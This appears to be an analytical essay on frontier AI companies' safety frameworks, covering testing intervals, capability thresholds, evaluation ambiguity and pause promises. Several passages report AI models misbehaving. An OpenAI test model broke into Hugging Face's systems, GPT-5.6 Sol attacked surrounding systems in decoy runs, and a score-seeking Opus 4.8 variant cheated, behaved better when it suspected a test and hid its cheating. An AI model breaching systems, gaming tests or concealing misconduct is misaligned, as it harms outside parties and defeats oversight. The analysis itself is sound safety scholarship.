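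Both statements could be true. AI may do a large share of the research while the overall pace stays the same, if other sources of progress are shrinking. Anthropic discussed this possibility in July, when it clarified that a steady pace would not meet its threshold for automated research even if the pace would have been far slower without AI. Things may also have changed at Google between October and late November, or the executive may have spoken more loosely in an interview than his company does in a risk report. No outsider has examined Google the way METR examined Anthropic, so it is hard to say which explanation is right.

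For a testing schedule, it doesn't matter whether people or machines are responsible for the progress. If Google's pace is steady, its testing intervals are about as safe as they were a year ago. The faster launches described in the interview could still be a problem, because every new model needs an assessment and testers have less time for each one.

### What happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

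In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills when the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted accidentally breaching outside institutions during tests, and that Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August.

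OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do. This fits OpenAI's own account that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly the internal use of frontier models and its largest training runs, and had left out some other runs in which models could use tools. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget as long as the company knows which models are dangerous, but OpenAI was relying on an estimate of the model's ability that was too low.

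OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but those safeguards did not apply during the test in which the model broke out. OpenAI now isolates such tests more strictly. It also monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra.

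OpenAI built a follow-up test with decoy targets to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking. The more capable model was therefore safer in this respect, which is another reason not to treat a capability score as a measure of danger.

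Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but it raised the same question about pace. When OpenAI restricted work on the model in August, it had only a few days of test results. OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, and later confirmed it. It had released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February, about six months earlier. That is about the longest gap Anthropic allows between Risk Reports.

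OpenAI noticed Astra's abilities before release and acted while it was still unsure, which is how the framework should work. The Hugging Face incident is much closer to a missed trigger. It isn't clear that the model had crossed any formal threshold, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model only before release. But OpenAI learned that the model could do real damage after it had already done some.

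### Sudden jumps and fast, steady growth

Faster-than-expected growth and sudden jumps in capability undermine different parts of a safety framework, though people often describe both as AI moving too fast. Imagine a company that tests every six months and keeps a threefold safety margin. If capabilities grow smoothly but faster than expected, the company can keep its framework working by testing every three months. If instead a single training run produces a model ten times as capable as the last one, the margin is too small, and more frequent tests of the old model would have given no warning. The company would need to test during the run and have its safeguards ready before the run starts.

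The evidence so far points mostly to fast, steady growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps, even though companies had trained several much bigger models. Anthropic's internal data look similar. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single leap at Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no change in pace otherwise. When METR's chart includes the internal models, it shows a steady acceleration instead.

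This suggests that how sudden progress looks depends on who is looking. A regulator or rival who sees only released models will see jumps, because the company has kept the intermediate models to itself. The company's own testers can see the smaller steps if they test internal models instead of waiting for a release.

A smooth trend can still produce an abrupt change in one ability. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of an attack right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to about 60%. These numbers are invented, but many thresholds similarly depend on completing a whole task. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity requires a model to do the whole job without human help. For such thresholds, it is better to track the separate steps than to wait for the first complete success.

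### Can companies plan around a smooth trend?

There is a good case that the tests can keep up. In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker defends straight lines on a logarithmic chart as a default forecast, because they have persisted while the scale of AI training changed enormously. If a company knows that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it can test every three months, or go back to a rule based on effective compute. Its preparations may also speed up. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and thinks this will allow its safeguards to keep pace with the models' abilities.

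The main difficulty is that the growth rate keeps changing. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's latest figure is equivalent to about 110. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but every revision has shortened the doubling time. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, but the actual figure was up to 27 hours on harder tasks. Specialists have also underestimated the pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

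Becker allows that growth could also slow, for example if companies run short of computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier update, includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. That hasn't happened so far. Testing too often wastes some staff time, but testing too rarely is worse because a company may miss a dangerous model.

Preparation is also less certain to speed up than capabilities are. Software defences may improve along with the models, but an outside reviewer still has to read the evidence, and Anthropic gives its reviewers 30 days. Tests also take time to build. A skilled person can need most of a working week to try a 27-hour task once, and after two more doublings in task length, one attempt would take nearly three weeks. Becker warns that such long tasks could become difficult to build and check in the time between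 evaluations. Some existing tests are already too easy. Astra scored 100% on one of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, and OpenAI had to build a new version from 20 newer software flaws, partly because the model might have seen the old answers.

Planning seems feasible, but only for a company that keeps re-estimating the trend and allows for error in its estimates. None of the three frameworks explicitly requires this.

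### Indicators, and the failure to expect

The simplest indicator is the time between full assessments divided by the current doubling time. Anthropic's six-month limit was a little under one doubling on the old trend and is now about 1.7. A company could commit to keeping this ratio below one, and outsiders could check it using publication dates and METR's figures. They could also track how old the evidence is when an independent reviewer comments on it.

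Forecast errors would be more informative but are harder to get. Before each large training run, the company could write down the scores it expects, then publish them once the model is out. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the data it received included a forecast of a future model's metrics, so Anthropic already makes such forecasts. Errors in both directions would be normal, but if the models beat the forecast three times in a row, the margin is probably too small. It would also help to know what share of a company's dangerous-capability tests its best model has nearly maxed out, because those tests can no longer show how far the model is from a threshold.

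If this assumption fails, the most likely result is a missed trigger, where the company follows its testing schedule but the model becomes dangerous between two tests or during one. The next most likely result is a duty the company can't meet. If it needs nine months to build the safeguards for the next level and its models reach that level in six, it will notice the trigger in time but won't have the safeguards ready.

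A company can reduce the risk from a missed trigger by using some safeguards whether or not it believes a model needs them. OpenAI's new monitoring rule largely does this, because it covers every training run and every evaluation with tools of models above a certain level of ability. But OpenAI still has to judge which models are as capable as Sol, and it got a similar judgement wrong in the summer.

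## Can the tests tell when a threshold has been crossed?

Testing more often helps only if the tests give a usable answer. Frameworks assume that a capability threshold is a definite boundary, and that evidence can show whether a model has crossed it. The evidence has to be clear enough that the company must act on it, even though its leaders would usually prefer to find the model below the threshold. It also has to persuade governments and rivals, because a company can't provide some of the safeguards alone.

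*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats deciding whether a threshold has been crossed as a measurement problem. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so companies infer it from test scores and from experts' attempts to misuse the model. The measurement is valid if it captures what the company means by danger, and reliable if different assessors get the same result. The paper addresses Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the company has since replaced, but the distinction is still useful. In biology, the main difficulty is validity. Reliability is a problem in automated research, where informed people disagree about much the same evidence.

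### The zone of ambiguity in biology

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear event. The company would add its own safeguards, then use the evidence to convince governments and other companies to act. In a February post introducing version 3, Anthropic (2026) concluded that this had mostly not happened. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

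Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of its quick, easy tests, so it can no longer point to failed tests as evidence that a model is harmless. But a model that passes may still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon, since a person with perfect instructions can still kill the cells. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but those results were ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

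Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet to help them. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

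The trial is good evidence that a model can pass a knowledge test without being able to coach a beginner through laboratory work. It is weaker evidence that the models were harmless, because the range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling of success. It also provides little evidence about Anthropic's actual thresholds. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who might get more out of the same advice. The trial did not study well-funded teams, which are the concern of the higher threshold.

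The trial provides even less evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer. They may be much better at spotting a beginner's mistake from a photograph or a description, or the difficulty may lie in manual skills that no chatbot can supply. Only another trial could settle this, and its models would probably also be out of date by the time it finished. Slow trials may be more useful for finding out which quick tests predict success in the laboratory, so that companies can rely on those tests for newer models.

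In May 2026 Anthropic also changed what it is trying to measure when it revised its threshold for new kinds of weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to be whether a model could "significantly help" and is now whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model could therefore give significant help and remain below the new threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substituting for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. The new wording is more specific, but it isn't obviously easier to test, since nobody can ethically have a team build a new weapon to see whether the team still needs the expert.

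### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research avoids the laboratory, and the company has all the relevant data. It still proved hard to apply.

There are two ways to meet it. One is replacement of the whole research staff by models, at no more than five times the cost. The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

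- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It has to double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
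- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. AI could also make each researcher twice as productive without doubling the rate, since twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

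Anthropic must therefore estimate how fast it would have improved without AI, which it can't observe. The estimate gets harder every year, as fewer of its researchers work without AI.

The measures also conflict on replacement, though it looks simpler. In Anthropic's internal test CoBench, a model must find the root causes of problems that the company's staff once had to solve. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could replace its research staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release an internal model called Model 2. That model scored 62.8% on CoBench, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which looks like a big step towards the threshold. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capabilities index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He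 suspects that the company built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it broad skills.

CoBench is probably closer to what the threshold describes, but it isn't a direct measure either. It leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably solve, so Model 2's score of 62.8% is not the share of all research work it can do. Finding the cause of a known problem is also different from deciding which problem is worth a month of work.

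### The rewordings of April and July

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In April 2026 it changed how it defined the threshold in practice. Anthropic described that update as mostly clarification, but acknowledged that this part included some substantive changes.

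Under the July revision, a steady or slowing pace of progress does not count as crossing the threshold, no matter how much slower progress would have been without AI. Anthropic reasoned that whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

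Basing the threshold on the overall pace of research is reasonable if the concern is runaway speed. It also makes the threshold somewhat easier to check, since the pace has to double, or Anthropic has to expect it to. The drawback is that AI could take over most of the company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as results arrived at the usual pace. By then, people might understand much less of how the company builds its models.

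Applying the March 2025 text to the models of mid-2026 shows how the wordings differ. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August Risk Report, a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers were starting to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. If they are right, the old entry-level threshold would be close, while replacing the entire research staff is still some way off. Anthropic's current policy says that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible, but doesn't set any for research. An entry-level threshold would be useful because the company could test it on actual junior tasks before having to judge whether AI could replace the entire research staff.

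### Four verdicts in three months

Anthropic and METR assessed the threshold four times between August and November 2026.

| Date | Assessment | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Models and pace as of 15 July | Faster because of AI, but by less than a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR's review of that report | The same models and pace | Plausibly over the threshold |
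| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | One new model | Threshold not met, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended securities filing | Overall pace and future models | Threshold met |

Anthropic was less certain in August than its public report suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

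In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year rather than an 81-fold one. No existing measure of AI progress can reliably distinguish the two. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate as a best guess, but a reader would reasonably have thought the company was further from the threshold than it was.

METR did not conclude that the July models had definitely crossed the threshold either. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In October, a separate METR assessment of Anthropic put progress at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had not worked on that assessment, as saying after reading it that the dramatic-acceleration threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She had newer evidence than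 the August report contained, so her view does not directly contradict it. But it shows that when an estimate is this close to the threshold, the conclusion depends heavily on who interprets it.

The two November statements conflict less than they appear to, because they assess different things. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model, Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model was close to replacing its researchers and did not consider it to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the filing, Anthropic assessed the pace of the whole company. It said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current models. The policy allows the company to meet the threshold even if its newest model does not, because the doubling can be either observed or expected.

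Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind it is over. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing and found that on 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. If the company had waited until it could observe a doubling, it might well have made the same mistake again.

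The disadvantage is that an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its forecasts are among the material it kept private.

It is also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. Under the policy, the company must get a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that its pace met the threshold but that its newest released model did not. Someone could argue that the duty applies now, or that it applies only once a particular model meets the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". A threshold that describes a company's pace should probably come with duties for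 the company that don't depend on a particular model.

Mowshowitz quotes the August report as calling this threshold a potential early warning of something much more extreme, in which automation compounds and produces a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. The warning may leave less time than "early" suggests. The threshold is two years of normal progress in one year, and if the normal gain is ninefold a year, a thousandfold gain is only a little over three years of normal progress. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic is worried about progress that keeps accelerating, not about one fast year.

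### Models that recognise a test

Honest results can be hard to interpret, but a model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly reasoned about whether it was being tested. Anthropic found that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour, generally making it follow safety expectations more closely.

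The August report describes a more controlled experiment. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating, then gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. According to Mowshowitz, the model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the desired behaviour in the test was not to cheat. Presenting the exercise this way made no significant difference to the model before this training. In other settings, when the researchers said they would check for cheating, the model often tried to hide its cheating.

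The experiment shows that a model can learn to behave well in a test without behaving well elsewhere. It can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary models, because Anthropic deliberately trained this one to chase scores.

This matters most for thresholds that depend on what a model tends to do. Anthropic's argument that its models will not sabotage its work relies partly on how they behave in tests. Anthropic thinks test awareness only partly undermines this evidence. Mowshowitz thinks it undermines the evidence quite a bit, and much more if the model really is dangerously misaligned. He seems right about the misaligned case, because such a model has the most reason to look for signs of a test.

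For thresholds that depend on what a model can do, the equivalent danger is that the model deliberately does badly on the test. None of these examples shows a model hiding a dangerous skill. A company could look for deliberate underperformance by comparing test scores with everyday performance. If a model did poorly on a research test but engineers relied on it for the same kind of work, the low score would be suspicious. This comparison works well for programming but badly for weapons, because there is no everyday performance to observe.

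### Is "cannot rule out" good enough?

One reply is that a company doesn't need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it can apply the safeguards as soon as it can't rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, and Anthropic says it has done the same. In 2024, Kasirzadeh recommended something similar for the higher safety levels, with a larger margin and the burden of proof on the developer.

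Keeping safeguards in place until a model is proven safe works well as protection against a missed trigger. It also improves the company's incentives. If safeguards applied only after proof of danger, a company could avoid them by testing badly. Under this rule, the company has a reason to pay for better tests, because only a better test can get the safeguards lifted.

But the rule becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model passes the quick biology tests, "cannot rule out" is true of all of them, and the threshold no longer distinguishes a slightly worrying model from a very dangerous one. Following the rule also becomes more expensive at higher levels. Anthropic could add its current biological safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, but it doubts that this will be true of stronger ones. A company that readily adds a filter when it cannot rule out a danger may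 be much less willing to stop training for the same reason.

The most serious weakness is that the precaution gives others little reason to act. Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty makes for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A government considering costly restrictions on several companies will want to know whether the danger is real, and a company's statement that it couldn't exclude the danger does little to settle that. A rival can reply that its own experts are less worried. So the precaution protects the public from one company's model but does little about the others, although the original hope was that a threshold would get everyone to act.

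Companies could reduce this problem by publishing how likely they think it is that a model has crossed the line, and which result would change that estimate. For example, a company could say that the chance is about 30%, and that success in a particular laboratory study would raise it to 70%. A government could then weigh or dispute those figures. They would be rough, and a company might shade them in its own favour, but they would still be more useful than a statement that only says a risk exists.

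### Measuring the ambiguity

The most useful indicator is the time between a company's first stated doubt and its decision. OpenAI took 25 days to decide about Astra's hacking skills. In biology, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 and was still calling the evidence ambiguous nine months later. For automated research, SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it knew, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, that future models would be close to its threshold for autonomous research. Anthropic released that model in November 2025, almost a year before the determination, and reworded the threshold in the meantime.

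A short delay isn't always good, since a company could decide quickly by not checking carefully. The most important comparison is between the delay and the time between models. If a decision takes longer than building the next model, the company will always be deciding about an old one.

Disagreement between inside and outside assessors is a second indicator, as long as one records their reasoning as well as their verdicts. Verdicts alone would have shown only agreement in METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of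 the model, persuaded it.

By August the dispute had shifted from the quality of the argument to whether the models had crossed the threshold. If that disagreement keeps growing, the threshold is probably too vague to bind anyone. If it shrinks only because the company has reworded the threshold, outsiders should check whether the new wording also made it easier to stay below the threshold.

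## Will competitors hold back too, and could a company tell if they did?

If one company stops work on a dangerous model and a rival finishes a similar one a month later, the first company has delayed the danger to the public by about a month. A company writing a safety framework has to decide what to promise in that situation. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop anyway, with one exception in a footnote. Its firmest promises to delay now depend on what it knows about its competitors. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases something dangerous.

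### Anthropic's old promise to pause

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 2.2, from May 2025, it explained what it would do if a model needed stronger safeguards before they were ready. It would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If that failed, it would withdraw the model from the public, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

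An exception in a footnote said Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so created a serious risk for the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, the company would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

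Anthropic removed the promise to pause in February 2026. Its current policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all held back, but nobody gains much by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

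When it announced the change, Anthropic also gave a more practical reason. The safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to provide alone. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

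The practical reason explains less than it seems to, because a company that can't build a safeguard can still stop training. The old promise covered that case. Anthropic was no longer willing to accept a pause of unknown length while its rivals carried on, so the decision depends on the collective action argument.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and other critics accused Anthropic of breaking an unconditional promise. The promise was not quite unconditional, because a footnote allowed an exception, but only if a rival behaved dangerously first. Instead of using this exception, Anthropic rewrote the promise. It writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and that it wants to prepare for it. Anthropic made the change openly and before the hardest duties came due, which is better than doing so two weeks before a launch. Even so, anyone who had relied on the old text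 was left with a weaker promise.

The difference mattered in November, when Anthropic determined that its pace of progress met its threshold for automated research. The 2025 policy set a similar threshold at double the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024, and a model that reached it needed security strong enough to stop theft by states. The two thresholds use different baselines, so Anthropic might not have crossed the old one. If it had, it would have had to provide that security or hold the models back. Under the current policy, it plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical AI development and regular checks on how its models behave, but it does not have to hold models back until these are finished.

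### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

Appendix A of the current policy describes three scenarios in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic has to know | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
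| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

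Only the first two scenarios can require Anthropic to delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. A model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon would not trigger either duty unless it also crossed that threshold.

The duty to delay also ends once the company loses its lead. Suppose Anthropic needs nine months to build adequate safeguards and its nearest rival is four months behind. Anthropic would wait four months and could then go ahead without the safeguards. That is a sensible way to use a lead, but it is much weaker than a promise to wait until the model is safe.

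The biggest gap is between the two scenarios. If Anthropic has three close competitors, two careful and one reckless, it is not far enough ahead for the first duty to apply, and the reckless competitor rules out the second. This situation is the most dangerous of the three and seems at least as likely as the other two. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. It added language about this in April, mostly to clarify that the appendix does not prevent it from being more cautious.

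Anthropic's promise in the appendix to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful in public. A rival that can prove its safeguards are good obliges Anthropic to match them, but only if all the other rivals can prove that theirs are good too.

### OpenAI's right to adjust

OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to do the following:

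- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- judge that the change would not add significantly to the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line, among others, when the framework came out. The last condition offers more protection than it may seem to, because two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. If both had this clause and applied it correctly, only the more careful one could use it, and it would have to stop relaxing its safeguards before it reached its rival's level. But both may sincerely believe they are the more careful one, because each knows its own safeguards in detail and the other's mostly from publications.

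The limit can also be very low. If another developer released a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards a great deal and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would then constrain it, and a company can satisfy that condition by arguing that the damage has already been done.

Other companies' policies contain similar reasoning. Google DeepMind counts weaker safeguards on equally capable public models as a point in favour of releasing its own. The Future of Life Institute found that four companies, including Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause even if others did not. xAI has little need for an exception for competitors because its thresholds are so loosely worded.

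### Why every company's share of the risk looks small

All these clauses cover only marginal risk, meaning the danger that one company adds. This can go wrong. In a hypothetical case, two labs are building similar models, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on which of them continue.

| | Lab B continues | Lab B stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A continues | 10% | 9% |
| Lab A stops | 9% | 3% |

Suppose Lab A is considering whether to stop its work. If Lab B continues, A's stopping would reduce the risk only from 10% to 9%, so A reports that its work adds one percentage point and decides that the benefits are worth it. Lab B does the same calculation and reaches the same decision, explaining that stopping would achieve little because of A's work. Neither lab has made a mistake, but if both stopped, the risk would fall to 3%. Their two reports therefore account for only two of the seven percentage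 points by which they could reduce the risk together.

What A can achieve also depends on B. If B has already stopped, A can bring the risk down from 9% to 3%, which is six points instead of one. Whether the labs can get there depends on how much each is willing to sacrifice:

- If each lab would stop to prevent half a point of risk, both stop without any agreement.
- If it would take three points, neither stops first, but each would stop if it were sure that the other would. A conditional promise could solve the problem, as long as each can check on the other.
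- If it would take six and a half points, both would prefer a joint halt to carrying on. But once one had stopped, the other would do better by continuing, so they would need someone to enforce the agreement.
- If it would take eight points, even a joint halt would not seem worthwhile to them.

Anthropic's appendix makes most sense in the three-point case. An unconditional promise to pause makes most sense if a lab would stop even to prevent very little, or if its pause would persuade others to follow. The real numbers are unknown and could differ from those in the table. If one lab were far ahead, or if the others depended on copying its models, it might prevent four points instead of one by stopping alone, and the argument from collective action would be much weaker.

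Anthropic puts some limits on its own use of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

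These requirements make it harder to use the argument quietly. However, Anthropic decides whether the argument plays the "major role" that requires approval from the board and the Trust. It also doesn't have to estimate how much the risk would fall if its competitors stopped too. In the example, Lab A could meet all of these requirements and still report one point. It would be useful to publish both figures, one for stopping alone and one for stopping together. The second would be a guess, but it would show readers and governments how much an agreement could reduce the risk.

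### What one company can see of another

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. How much it can learn from what rivals publish depends more on whether a careless rival could publish the same thing than on the amount published.

Suppose Anthropic thinks a rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, as if it were drawn at random from 100 careful labs and 100 careless ones. If 90 of the careful labs and 80 of the careless ones have published a safety framework, then 90 of the 170 labs with a framework are careful. Seeing a framework should raise Anthropic's confidence that the rival is careful from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose instead that outsiders inspect the labs' internal practices, and 90 careful labs but only 20 careless ones get a clean report. A clean report should raise Anthropic's confidence from 50% to 82%, because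 90 of the 110 labs with one are careful.

The percentages are invented, but the reasoning has practical consequences. A missing framework is more informative than a published one. In the example, only 10 of the 30 labs without a framework are careful, so confidence that such a lab is careful falls to 33%. Once the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, as California's now does, having one is hardly any evidence of care. Even 82% confidence may not be enough. If "strong evidence" means 95% confidence, a review that passes 90% of careful labs must pass fewer than 5% of careless ones.

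To keep its promise to match its competitors, Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. If it had four competitors and were 82% confident that each was careful, the chance that all four were careful would be about 45%, assuming independence. If its only evidence were their published frameworks, that chance would be about 8%.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, are more informative than frameworks because they contain results. OpenAI told everyone, including its competitors, that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which a careless company would have had little reason to do. But a system card covers a model the company has decided to release, while the promises in Appendix A concern models that competitors will "soon develop", which are mostly internal.

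Incident reports are hard to interpret because a careful company looks for incidents and finds more of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed this summer that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. A rival that disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked. Tests by outsiders help because they can produce results that a company can't keep to itself. For example, according to Liu's (2026) article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the brakes"), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation.

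Even a pause is hard for outsiders to verify. Liu reports that in August OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety. Some online commentators suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and Liu agrees that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a run that went badly. OpenAI released Astra sixteen days after announcing the pause, so a rival watching only its releases might not have noticed the pause.

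More openness would help, but it could also speed up rivals, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its own pace. This precaution is reasonable, but it means Anthropic is least willing to share the evidence most likely to convince a rival. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's) could see the evidence and publish only the conclusion.

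### China and the distillation dispute

Chinese labs are the hardest for American companies to assess, and the two governments disagree about how those labs have kept up. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July. An unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

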